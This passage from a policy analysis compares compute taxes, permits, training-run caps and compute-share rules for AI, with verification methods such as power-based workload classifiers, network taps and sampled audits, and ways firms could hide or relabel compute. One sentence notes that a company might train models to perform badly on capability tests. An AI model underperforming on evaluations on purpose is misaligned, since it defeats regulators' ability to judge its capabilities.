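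A chip with an allowance would work like a prepaid electricity meter. A government could load a firm's permits onto its chips, and the firm would not need to declare its use. But Ansari cites an estimate that on-chip mechanisms would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread. If work began in January 2027, they would become widespread between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. Until then, most computing would take place on chips without meters, which owners would have a reason to keep running. Experts disagree about this schedule. Those consulted by the UN Scientific Advisory Board gave estimates for hardware verification between states that ranged from two years and tens of millions of dollars to "total impossibility".

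### What kind of work is it?

Regulators need to know what chips are used for if they cap training runs or issue permits that cover only training or only inference, but not if they tax all compute.

During training, thousands of chips calculate at the same time, pause to exchange results and start again, so their power use rises and falls in a recognisable pattern about once a second. Power use during inference is less regular because users' requests arrive at random. In April, Ansari cited classifiers (programs that sort jobs into types) that identified AI training with 95 percent accuracy when nobody was trying to fool them. Ansari found no systematic tests against disguised work and no published false-alarm rate for methods based on power, but researchers have since produced both.

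In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a probe around the power cables of a single Nvidia H200, the H100's successor. They recorded the probe's readings while the chip ran 17 language models and 25 kinds of work unrelated to AI. Their classifier separated training from inference and from other computing with 97 percent accuracy on models that were not in its training data. They then tried four ways of disguising training as inference. A version of the classifier trained on other disguises, but not the one being tested, still detected at least 99 percent of the training in three of the four cases.

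*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) took the opposite approach. Its monitor learned only what permitted work looks like and flagged anything else, so Kimpson did not have to anticipate every disguise. The monitor flagged at least 99.9 percent of the five-second intervals that contained training, including training disguised in five ways. It also caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among inference, typically within three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

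That is an excellent result for one chip, but 100,000 chips with the same false alarm rate would raise more than 11,000 false alarms an hour. A verifier would probably have to ignore isolated alarms and respond only when many chips raised alarms together, as should happen during a large training run. The method also depends on an honest and complete recording of the permitted work. When Kimpson left out one kind of permitted work, the monitor could raise alarms almost constantly, which made the mistake obvious. The monitor could also miss hidden training, with no sign that anything was wrong, when the recording itself included training.

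Probes on individual chips may also reveal too much. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) cites earlier work in which the magnetic field around a GPU's power cable revealed the structure of the neural network running on it, which a developer might consider a trade secret. The paper itself uses readings that GPUs already produce, such as power draw. Collecting these doesn't slow the GPUs, but the verifier has to trust the machine that supplies them.

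A power meter on the whole building is less intrusive. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, simulated a meter that took at least two readings a second. It detected at least 96 percent of undisguised training runs within five minutes, with a false alarm rate of 1 percent. Only one of eight concealment methods worked well, and the meter still detected at least 87 percent of the runs that used it over a full day. Small-scale experiments suggested that a developer using this method would need 93 to 267 percent more compute to train an equally good model.

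That extra cost would make this kind of concealment pointless as a way to avoid a tax. Suppose a training run needs chips that rent for $100 million, and the tax is half the rental price, as in the example of fines. An honest firm would pay $150 million in total, while a firm that hid the run would pay between $193 million and $367 million in rent alone. A firm that expected a forbidden run to give it a $5 billion lead might still accept the cost, so the detection rate matters more for a cap than for a tax. Kimpson and colleagues have not yet tested the meter on a real data centre, and they note that other work with a similar rhythm would also trigger it.

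None of these methods can show whether several training jobs belong to the same model, which a regulator needs to know to enforce a cap.

### Is the declared work the work that was done?

To find out which operations went into which model, a verifier has to compare the firm's records with what the chips actually did. Yonadav Shavit proposed in 2023 doing this by checking a small random sample. Chips would occasionally save a snapshot of the model they were training, and the developer would keep a record of the whole run. Inspectors would choose chips at random, read their snapshots and repeat short stretches of training to see whether the developer's record led to those snapshots. Ansari rates such proofs of training as requiring R&D, because nobody has yet shown that they are secure against a determined cheater or that they would work efficiently on the largest runs.

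In August 2026, Naci Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, set out a complete system based on sampling. Cankaya works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and designed it for rival states that would not trust each other's chips. It could be added to existing data centres, and works in four steps:

1. Devices called network taps copy all the data that enters or leaves a group of chips. They convert it into hashes, which are short codes that change if anyone alters the data but don't reveal what the data says. Only the hashes go to the verifier.
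2. The operator keeps the original data, along with a list of which job each part belongs to.
3. The verifier later picks some hashes at random. The operator has to supply the matching data to a sealed set of computers inside its own data centre.
4. Those computers, which different parties supply and which check one another, repeat the recorded work. They compare the results and report only whether they match and whether the work was allowed.

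The operator cannot rewrite its records, because the altered records would not match the hashes. It also cannot easily hide a job, because hidden work is of little use unless its results leave the chips, and everything that leaves has to match a declared job. The verifier learns when data moved and whether the samples passed, but not what any customer asked or how the model works.

Nobody has built the whole system. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) presents a detailed design for the taps, and the engineering company Amodo Design is testing tap hardware. Cankaya has written software that reproduces the output of a small language model exactly. Methods for verifying training are less developed, partly because chips exchange far more data during training than a tap can easily record.

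### Can a computer repeat its work exactly?

Repeating a calculation on AI chips can give a different answer, because the chips round their results and the order in which they add numbers can affect the total. Suppose a chip keeps three significant digits and has to add 1.00, 0.004 and 0.004. If it starts with 1.00, it rounds 1.004 down to 1.00 twice and ends with 1.00. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 1.008, which rounds to 1.01. Running a large model involves trillions of such additions, often split across many chips.

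One reader of Cankaya's draft objected that exact repetition would require all the software to be deterministic, always giving the same result from the same starting point. A single unpredictable component would invalidate the comparison, and any software update might introduce one. Developers would have to rebuild their systems or accept slower ones, so even honest firms would want to move their work to unmonitored chips.

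Cankaya replied that inference software is usually already deterministic under the same conditions. He had run identical requests repeatedly on different hardware, and results varied unpredictably only when several processes updated the same number in whatever order they finished. Otherwise a verifier can reproduce the result from a short list of facts, such as the type of chip, the software versions and the number of requests the chip handled together. Only the number of requests changes from moment to moment, and the operator can log it.

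The reader conceded the point for inference but not for training, where every step depends on the one before. Shavit's snapshots would let verifiers start in the middle of a run, but the steps they repeat would still have to match the original closely enough to rule out a false record. Cankaya himself suggests starting with inference and auditing finished models until researchers can verify training. That order is a problem for a cap on training runs, which depends on verifying training.

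### How many samples are enough?

Suppose a share f of a firm's records is false, and the verifier checks n of them at random. The chance of catching at least one false record is

1 − (1 − f)^n

If 1 percent of the records are false, checking 300 at random has about a 95 percent chance (1 − 0.99^300) of finding at least one false record. This chance hardly depends on whether there are a million records or a billion. If false records are rarer, more samples are needed for the same chance of finding one.

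| Samples checked | Chance of a catch if 1% of records are false | Chance of a catch if 0.1% are false |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 10% |
| 300 | 95% | 26% |
| 1,000 | Almost 100% | 63% |
| 3,000 | Almost 100% | 95% |

The 100,000-chip fleet performs about 3.5 × 10^26 operations in a hundred days. If its owner disguised a training run of 10^26 operations as customer service, 29 percent of the recorded work would be false, and a verifier who checked nine samples would have a 95 percent chance of catching it. The verifier would have to choose samples in proportion to the compute behind them, or it could miss a few huge jobs among millions of small ones. For a tax, 300 clean samples would put an upper limit of about 1 percent on the share of work that was falsely recorded. That is far more precise than the 30 percent margin the European Commission allows in reports of training compute.

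These figures assume that each check is reliable. If a check detected a false record only half the time, the verifier would need about 600 samples instead of 300. False alarms are harder to deal with. If one honest record in a thousand failed its check because of a technical fault, an honest firm would have a 26 percent chance of at least one failure in 300 samples. A verifier used to false alarms might also dismiss evidence of a real violation. Cankaya acknowledges that the parties would need an agreed way to tell a fault from a fraud, but leaves the procedure for later.

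Zero-knowledge proofs could eventually replace the sealed computers. They let an operator show that a calculation gave a certain result without revealing the data behind it. Cankaya cites zkLLM, a system that took 803 seconds on one GPU to prove a single pass of a model with 13 billion parameters over 2,048 tokens. At that speed, three GPUs could prove 300 samples in a day. A model 100 times larger would need about 28 GPUs, if proof times kept growing as they have so far. That is a tiny share of a large fleet, so computing power is not the main obstacle for inference. However, the proofs work with whole numbers, and nobody has found a practical way to make them reproduce an AI chip's rounding exactly. Shavit considered them too inefficient for proving whole training runs.

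### Chips and records that nobody can sample

Sampling can check only machines that the verifier knows about, and only if their records are complete. If a firm registers 100,000 chips and hides another 20,000 in a secret building, all 300 samples will pass, and taking more would not reveal the hidden chips. The taps help keep records complete, but only for the cables they are attached to.

Baker and colleagues therefore separate the task of accounting for all the work at known data centres from the task of making sure that there are no hidden ones. The design in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* explicitly excludes the second task. When a reader of Cankaya's draft pointed out the same gap, Cankaya agreed that it was very important and said that the solutions seemed more political than technical.

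To fill this gap, Baker and colleagues propose six layers of verification, three that rely on technology and three that rely on whistleblowers, interviews with staff and national intelligence agencies. The human layers are closest to ready because they need no new devices, but how well they work depends on how many people know the secret and how loyal they are. It will probably remain possible to circumvent the technical layers until researchers make substantial progress.

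A tax office needs less from verification technology than a treaty does, because it has legal power over the firms it checks and can demand logs, enter buildings and fine firms that refuse. It is also usually up against a company trying to save money rather than a state with its own chip laboratories. Ansari argues that hardware doesn't have to be tamper-proof, as long as cheating costs companies more than compliance and attacks by states leave evidence. Ansari rates the methods that best suit domestic rules, such as cloud records and workload classification, as already available or close to it, and many of those that a treaty needs most as still requiring R&D.

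Christoph's comparison with a smokestack therefore works best for rented chips in a country that can inspect its cloud companies. It is weaker for chips a developer owns, and it fails for undeclared chips. The table assumes a government with legal access to every data centre it knows about.

| Fact to verify | Compute tax | Tradable permits | Training-run cap | Possible in 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
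| Number and location of declared chips | Needed | Needed | Needed | Yes, by inspection |
| Number of permits held | Not needed | Needed | Not needed | Yes, from an official register |
| Total operations on rented chips | Needed | Needed | Useful as an upper limit | Largely, from cloud companies' readings |
| Total operations on a firm's own chips | Needed | Needed | Useful as an upper limit | Roughly, from power use and audited logs |
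| Training or inference | Only if rates differ | Only if permits cover one of them | Needed | Partly, since the best results come from single chips and simulations |
| That recorded inference is genuine | Useful as a check | Useful as a check | Needed to rule out disguised training | In prototypes only |
| Which operations went into one model | Not needed | Only if permits apply to single runs | Needed | Not without relying on the developer's records |
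| That no hidden data centre exists | Needed | Needed | Needed | No, though large sites are hard to conceal |

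## How do taxes and permits compare with caps on training runs?

A tax or permit scheme depends only on a firm's total operations, but a cap on training runs also depends on which operations went into the same model. At 40 percent utilisation, the 100,000-chip fleet performs 3.5 × 10^26 operations in a hundred days. Under a cap of 10^26 operations per training run, its owner could use those operations to train three models at the cap, but could not use them all to train one model.

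An owner could break this cap without hiding any compute. It could spend 87 days training one model with 3 × 10^26 operations, declare every operation, and report the work as training three separate models. The owner would pay the full tax. Electricity meter readings and cloud bills would match the declaration, because the only false claim would be that the jobs were unrelated.

### Which operations belong to one model?

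A cap on training runs has to specify which computation counts toward it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) counts any process that adjusts a model's parameters, including pre-training and all later training. This definition appears to exclude using a finished model to write training examples for another model, because that adjusts no parameters.

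Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute proposes a much wider count in the appendixes to his 2025 essay, *Keep the Future Human*. He traces back from a model's output to every computation that could have changed it, including data preparation, training, fine-tuning and any earlier model that supplied examples. The trace stops only where a person has significantly changed the input.

The two definitions can lead to different results for distillation, in which a small model learns from the answers of a larger one. Suppose a developer uses 8 × 10^25 operations to train a large model and 3 × 10^25 to train a small one on its answers. If the regulator counts them separately, both are below a cap of 10^26. Aguirre's count includes the large model's training in the small model's total, which is then at least 1.1 × 10^26 and over the cap. His count is harder to evade, but it requires records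 that may go back years and belong to another company.

A regulator does not need such records for clusters too small to reach the cap. Scher and colleagues would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and require any cluster larger than 16 H100s to be at a monitored site. They calculate that 16 H100s, running at 50 percent utilisation with 8-bit numbers, would take two years to perform 10^24 operations. Inspectors could then concentrate on the records of monitored sites. They would still have to find unmonitored sites, which Scher and colleagues expect to become quite difficult for clusters of fewer than 100 chips.

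### Legal thresholds and proposed ceilings

The compute thresholds in force in December 2026 place duties on developers but don't limit how large a model they may train. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The developer must then test the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it from theft. California's SB 53 applies to models above 10^26 operations. Their developers must report serious safety incidents, and the largest developers must also publish how they manage catastrophic risks. New York and Illinois have passed similar laws, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

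Actual caps on training runs exist only in proposals. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023), an early draft, would ban developing AI systems above an agreed amount of compute. Aguirre suggests a limit of 10^27 operations in Keep the Future Human's *How to not build AGI*. Scher and colleagues drafted an agreement with three limits, all much lower.

| Operations | Source | What happens above this number | Time the 100,000-chip fleet needs |
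|---|---|---|---|
| 10^22 | Scher and colleagues | Inspectors must approve and may monitor the run | 4 minutes |
| 10^23 | Scher and colleagues | Ban on further training of models that predate the agreement | 42 minutes |
| 10^24 | Scher and colleagues | Ban on any training run | 7 hours |
| 10^25 | EU law | Duties for the developer | 3 days |
| 10^26 | California law | Duties for the developer | 29 days |
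| 10^27 | Aguirre | Ban on the model | 289 days |

California may go further. Zvi Mowshowitz's *RTFB* (2026) reports that legislators introduced two bills on 7 December 2026. AB 1 would lower the state's threshold to 10^25 and place independent evaluators inside companies, and SB 11 would impose an outright moratorium. A third bill, SB 27, would limit the share of compute that goes into AI research. None of them is law yet, and Congress could override them. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a federal draft that would block state rules on AI development for three years. Nobody had formally introduced it by early December, according to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026).

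A firm has much more to gain from lying about its compute when the law caps training runs than when the law only imposes duties above a threshold. In California, a developer that reports 9 × 10^25 operations instead of 1.1 × 10^26 avoids some tests and paperwork. If 10^26 were a cap, the same lie would let the developer keep a model that the law forbids.

| | Compute tax | Tradable permits | Training-run cap |
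|---|---|---|---|
| What the regulator must observe | Total operations | Total operations and permits held | Total operations, and which jobs built each model |
| What a false declaration gains | The tax on hidden use | The price of the missing permits | A forbidden model |
| What the rule limits | Nothing directly, though it makes all use dearer | The total | The largest run |
| If the regulator misjudges costs | Use is too high or too low | The permit price is too high or too low | Valuable runs may not happen, and no price reveals the loss |
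| As algorithms improve | The tax on a given ability falls | The same permits buy more ability | The same cap allows a more capable model |

### Hot spots

Carbon dioxide mixes through the whole atmosphere, so it doesn't matter where it is emitted, but soot falls near its source. If one factory buys most of a city's soot permits, the city stays within its limit while the factory's neighbours breathe most of the pollution. Environmental economists call a neighbourhood like this a hot spot.

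Permits can create hot spots in compute too. Suppose a government issues training permits for 2 × 10^26 operations. Two firms might each buy half and train a model with 10^26 operations. Or one firm might buy them all for a single run, twice the size that a cap of 10^26 would allow. A single large run is quite likely if the biggest model brings the biggest reward, since permits go to whoever will pay most for them.

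A cap prevents that run, but does not limit the number of smaller ones. Ten fleets of 100,000 chips could train 30 models of the maximum allowed size every hundred days, and would draw nearly 1,300 megawatts with or without the cap. A cap therefore suits a danger that comes from one exceptional model, but does almost nothing to limit electricity use.

The simplest remedy is to combine the permits with a ceiling on each run, much as Montero would let firms trade pollution permits but limit what any one firm may emit. With a ceiling of 10^26, permits for 2 × 10^26 would allow two runs of 10^26 but not a single larger one. The ceiling is harder to enforce on training runs than on factories, because a developer can move a half-trained model to another building and rename it, while a factory chimney stays in one place. The regulator would therefore have to trace which jobs belong to the same run,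 which ordinary permits do not require.

Risk weights like Christoph's could also discourage large runs if they rose with size. Suppose a run needs one permit for every 10^25 operations up to 10^26, and three for every 10^25 beyond that. A run of 2 × 10^26 operations then needs 40 permits, instead of 20 at a flat rate, and a firm with 20 permits can train only up to 1.33 × 10^26. A rich firm could still buy another 20. It could also avoid needing them by declaring the run as two equal, separate models, so enforcing the weights requires the same records as enforcing a cap.

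### Misjudging the cost and the danger

If a regulator misjudges what compute is worth, the error shows up in how much firms use under a tax or in the price of permits, but a cap provides no similar signal. Suppose training runs are capped at 10^26 operations. One developer could earn $1 billion from a medical model that needs 1.5 × 10^26 operations, while another has no use for a model larger than 5 × 10^25. The second developer can't sell its unused allowance to the first, and officials would hear about the lost $1 billion only from the first developer, which has an incentive to exaggerate.

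The regulator may also misjudge the danger. If harm rises sharply once a model passes a certain size, Weitzman's reasoning favours fixing a quantity, the size of the run, instead of a price. But whoever sets the cap has to know roughly where the sharp rise begins, and Scher and colleagues acknowledge that nobody does. They would prefer to limit what models can do, but no one can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it.

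Scher and colleagues respond by setting the ceiling very low, at 10^24 operations. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in August 2025, took about three times that to train, and between 50 and 100 models had passed the limit by the middle of that year. Scher and colleagues point out that the naval powers accepted limits in 1922 that forced them to scrap dozens of large warships. Their agreement would allow supervised exceptions, even above the ceiling, for work such as medical technology and self-driving cars.

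Aguirre's ceiling is a thousand times higher, although he too wants to prevent superintelligence. He concedes that a compute limit is a blunt tool, and that unless it is quite low, it probably won't prevent AI powerful enough to cause serious disruption. The two proposals reflect different judgements about how much to give up for the sake of caution, and little evidence could settle the matter before someone trains the models in question.

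### How quickly does each rule age?

Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a cap of 10^26 operations would have to drop to 3.3 × 10^25 after one year and 3.7 × 10^24 after three to block the same abilities. A tax weakens just as fast. At $0.70 per 10^18 operations, the tax on a run of 10^26 operations is $70 million, but after three years a developer could reach the same ability and pay only $2.6 million in tax. A permit scheme would by then have to issue a twenty-seventh as many permits to block the same abilities.

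Better algorithms reduce the compute needed to train a given model. A finance ministry might not mind, because firms may use the savings to compute more. For a safety regulator, though, better algorithms also make cheating harder to detect. If 16 H100s are the largest cluster that is safe to leave unmonitored today, that limit falls to about five after one year and less than one after three, and inspectors can't watch every chip. Scher and colleagues therefore want to restrict research into better algorithms as well, a step they call "normally a bad idea" but necessary here.

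Progress can also come in jumps. According to the same research, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the operations needed by a factor of about seven on its own, equivalent to nearly two years of ordinary progress. After another jump like that, a cap could be badly out of date before officials agree to change it.

The comparison depends heavily on who can change the tax rate or compute threshold. A government usually needs a new law to change a tax rate, but it can let an agency set a compute threshold. The European Commission can already update the AI Act's threshold without full approval from the European Parliament. Under the agreement proposed by Scher and colleagues, the head of a technical body could change a threshold immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless both the United States and China agreed to it.

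*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* proposes a way to choose the new threshold. Officials would give every new model a broad set of tests, and lower the threshold when a model matched the previous best with fewer operations. This works well for duties, but a ceiling is supposed to stop a dangerous model from existing at all, and officials would learn from these tests only after somebody had trained a better model. Because the tests are still imprecise, the paper also recommends a substantial safety margin.

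### Would a firm just pay the tax?

Mowshowitz doubts that a tax could prevent a disaster. In *Notes on Potential Future AI Tax Policy*, he responds to a proposal for a small tax on each request to a language model. Compute keeps getting cheaper, so he expects such a tax to cause little delay unless it makes up most of the cost of using the model. Tax offices also work slowly, and a dangerous system could cause damage long before anyone noticed that the tax was unpaid.

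His doubts are even more persuasive for training runs. At $0.70 per 10^18 operations, a run of 2 × 10^26 would cost $140 million in tax, which a firm would pay for a lead worth $5 billion. To make the run unprofitable, the government would have to charge more than $25 per 10^18 operations. At that rate, the tax on a chip that rents for $2 an hour would be $36 an hour. The tax would also apply at the same rate to a pupil's homework help as to the dangerous run, whereas a cap affects only the large run.

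Even so, Mowshowitz prefers a tax on training to a cap, with the tax rising faster than the size of the run. Suppose the tax is $70 million for 10^26 operations and grows with the square of the size. The tax on a run of 2 × 10^26 would be $280 million, and it would not reach $5 billion until about 8.5 × 10^26. This would roughly limit the largest run without ruining users of small models. He also thinks evasion would be easier to catch than with a tax on use, because officials could look at a finished model and ask whether its developer had paid.

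Enacting a cap does not guarantee that firms will obey it either. If the maximum fine is less than the lead is worth, a firm may exceed the cap and pay the fine. But a cap gives officials a reason to intervene before a run begins, whereas a tax collector would normally arrive after it ended. Under the agreement proposed by Scher and colleagues, a developer planning a run of more than 10^22 operations would have to submit its code, its data and an estimate of the total number of operations. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run in writing.

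### Ways around a cap

A developer can divide a run among several cloud companies or divide it over time. Scher and colleagues apply their limit of 10^23 operations on further training of older models to each run, so ten successive runs of 9 × 10^22 would add 9 × 10^23 operations without any of them crossing the limit. The inspectors would have to notice the pattern and refuse approval.

Some post-training is so efficient that counting its operations toward the cap does little to limit a model's capability. Heim and Koessler cite gains equivalent to multiplying training compute by five to twenty. With such a gain, a developer that stopped pre-training at 9 × 10^25 operations, just under a cap of 10^26, might end up with a model as capable as one trained with between 4.5 × 10^26 and 1.8 × 10^27. The post-training might use few enough operations to keep the total below the cap.

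Models can also become more capable by using more compute when they answer, which a training cap does not limit. Aguirre would add a speed limit of 10^20 operations a second for any one AI system, equal to the peak speed of the 100,000-chip fleet. At 40 percent utilisation, a single system running on every chip in that fleet would reach only 40 percent of the limit, so the limit would restrain only enormous systems.

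Scher and colleagues would leave inference on existing models unrestricted. They argue that governments should act before anyone trains a model that could do catastrophic harm, because once it exists, governments would also have to control its use, with more intrusive measures. They admit that their plan relies on capable models continuing to need a great deal of training compute, and that reasoning systems are an early sign that this may be changing.

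A tax on all compute has none of these gaps, because a developer pays the same whether the operations belong to one run or ten, and whether they train a model or help it answer. Permits for total use have the same advantage. Under either policy, a developer gains nothing by relabelling its work, though neither can single out the dangerous work.

### Fixing shares of compute

In August 2026, the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggested a different kind of rule, which would fix how AI companies divide their compute among uses. For example, they might have to devote at least 70 percent to inference for outside customers and at least 25 percent to safety research that they publish, leaving at most 5 percent for making models more capable.

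The owner of the 100,000-chip fleet would then have to devote at least 2.4 × 10^26 operations to customers and 8.6 × 10^25 to published safety research over a hundred days. Only 1.7 × 10^25 would remain for training and experiments. At that rate, a training run of 10^26 operations would take 19 months, though a company with ten times as many chips could finish it in two. A share rule limits each company's research in proportion to the size of its fleet but sets no cap, so a company that wants to do more research can buy more chips and find customers for most of them.

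Shares are less sensitive than totals to some kinds of false reporting. If the owner declares 30 percent utilisation instead of 40 for every use, it hides a quarter of its operations, but the shares don't change. Chip-hours are easier to check than operations, but they give the wrong shares if utilisation differs between tasks. Suppose 70,000 chips serve customers at 20 percent of peak, and another 30,000 do research at 60 percent. Customers then get 70 percent of the chip-hours but only 44 percent of the operations.

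Auditors with access like an employee's would check that work declared as customer inference was for outside customers. A company could still turn customer inference into training data by letting an outside firm generate data with its models and then buying it back, or by training on records of its customers' conversations. The AI Futures Project would forbid both and have auditors look for violations. It thinks staff interviews and whistleblower protection might be enough if the penalties were harsh.

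Safety research is harder to define, because the same experiment can make a model safer and more capable. The proposal mostly avoids the need for a definition by requiring publication. A company that used this compute for ordinary research would pay the whole cost and then share the results with its competitors. Auditors would check that the company had published its code and results, apart from approved exceptions such as code that would reveal a model's design. They would see the full records to make sure no useful advance stayed secret. The AI Futures Project would start with a share of about 5 percent and raise it towards 25 percent if the system worked.

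The project's forecasting model assumes that the rule begins once AI can fully automate software engineering. It also assumes that the published safety research improves AI capabilities as much as another 5 percent of compute would, so the effective share for capabilities is 10 percent. The model projects slower progress, but most of the extra time comes while AI is still relatively weak. The AI Futures Project considers this timing a serious drawback because it would rather have the time later, when the systems are more dangerous and could help more with safety research.

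The project acknowledges other weaknesses in the rule. Companies could generate training data before it began and use the data afterwards. Publishing everything might lead researchers to avoid experiments on their most advanced systems, which would make the safety work less relevant. Officials would adjust the shares by testing how capable new models were, so a company might train its models to do badly on the tests. The rule also gives no credit to a company that chooses a safer but more expensive design. The project describes a limit on each company's assessed risk as the ideal, but argues that fixed shares are harder for companies to argue their way around and for a hostile government to abuse.

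SB 27 would turn part of this idea into law. From April 2027, it would limit the share of their compute that the largest developers could use for AI research, though the bill does not yet give a percentage. It would also make them wait before using a new model to speed up that research. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), who advised one of the bill's sponsors, support it in *Analyzing SB 27* but list several flaws. Each developer could choose how to count operations, and would naturally pick the method that made its research share look smallest. Independent checks of the figures would not begin until October 2028, 18 months after the limit takes effect.

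Lifland and colleagues' main concern is an exemption for models trained with fewer than 10^25 operations. Better algorithms may soon let companies do most of their research with such models, in which case neither the limit nor the waiting period would slow them much. A company could also hand its research to a start-up that the bill does not cover. Both problems resemble those of a training-run cap, because the bill also uses the size of a run to decide which work it covers.

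### Combining the rules

Aguirre treats his ceiling as a backstop for other rules. Developers of highly capable, general and autonomous systems would be liable for any harm those systems caused, even if the developers weren't negligent. Models with less than a tenth of the ceiling's compute could qualify for ordinary liability instead. A licensing system would require stronger proof of safety as models became more capable. He expects liability to take effect first, because governments can clarify it without detailed technical standards, while licensing would need a new agency. The ceiling would apply even if a company could afford the damages or had persuaded the agency that its model was safe.

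Taxes and permits could do work that this plan leaves undone. A government might combine them with a cap for the 100,000-chip fleet as follows:

- A chip register would show that the fleet can perform at most 8.64 × 10^26 operations in a hundred days, whatever its owner declares.
- A ceiling of 10^26 on each model would prevent a hot spot.
- Training permits for 2 × 10^26 operations would limit the owner to two runs of that size, unless it bought more permits from others.
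- An electricity charge at Virginia's rate would also cover inference, and would bring in about $3.4 million over the hundred days, which could pay for auditors.

The government could add a limit on the share of compute used for research if it wanted to slow research without reducing service to customers. A cap on the size of training runs would then stop the largest companies from using their 5 percent for an enormous run. The AI Futures Project also mentions taxes and subsidies as ways to influence how companies use compute. A tax only on research compute would let a company exceed its share by paying, but would also give it a reason to pass research off as customer service.

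The regulator would have to set the cap low enough to allow for hidden use. Suppose a model becomes dangerous at 10^26 operations, and the owner can hide 8.6 × 10^25 operations over a hundred days by declaring 30 percent utilisation instead of 40. The owner could add these to a declared training run, so the legal cap would have to be 1.4 × 10^25 to keep the true total below 10^26, and lower still if the owner could hide work for longer. If auditors could limit false records to 1 percent of the fleet's work, the cap could rise to about 9.65 × 10^25. Better verification would therefore let honest developers use nearly seven times as much compute to train a model, with the same margin of safety.
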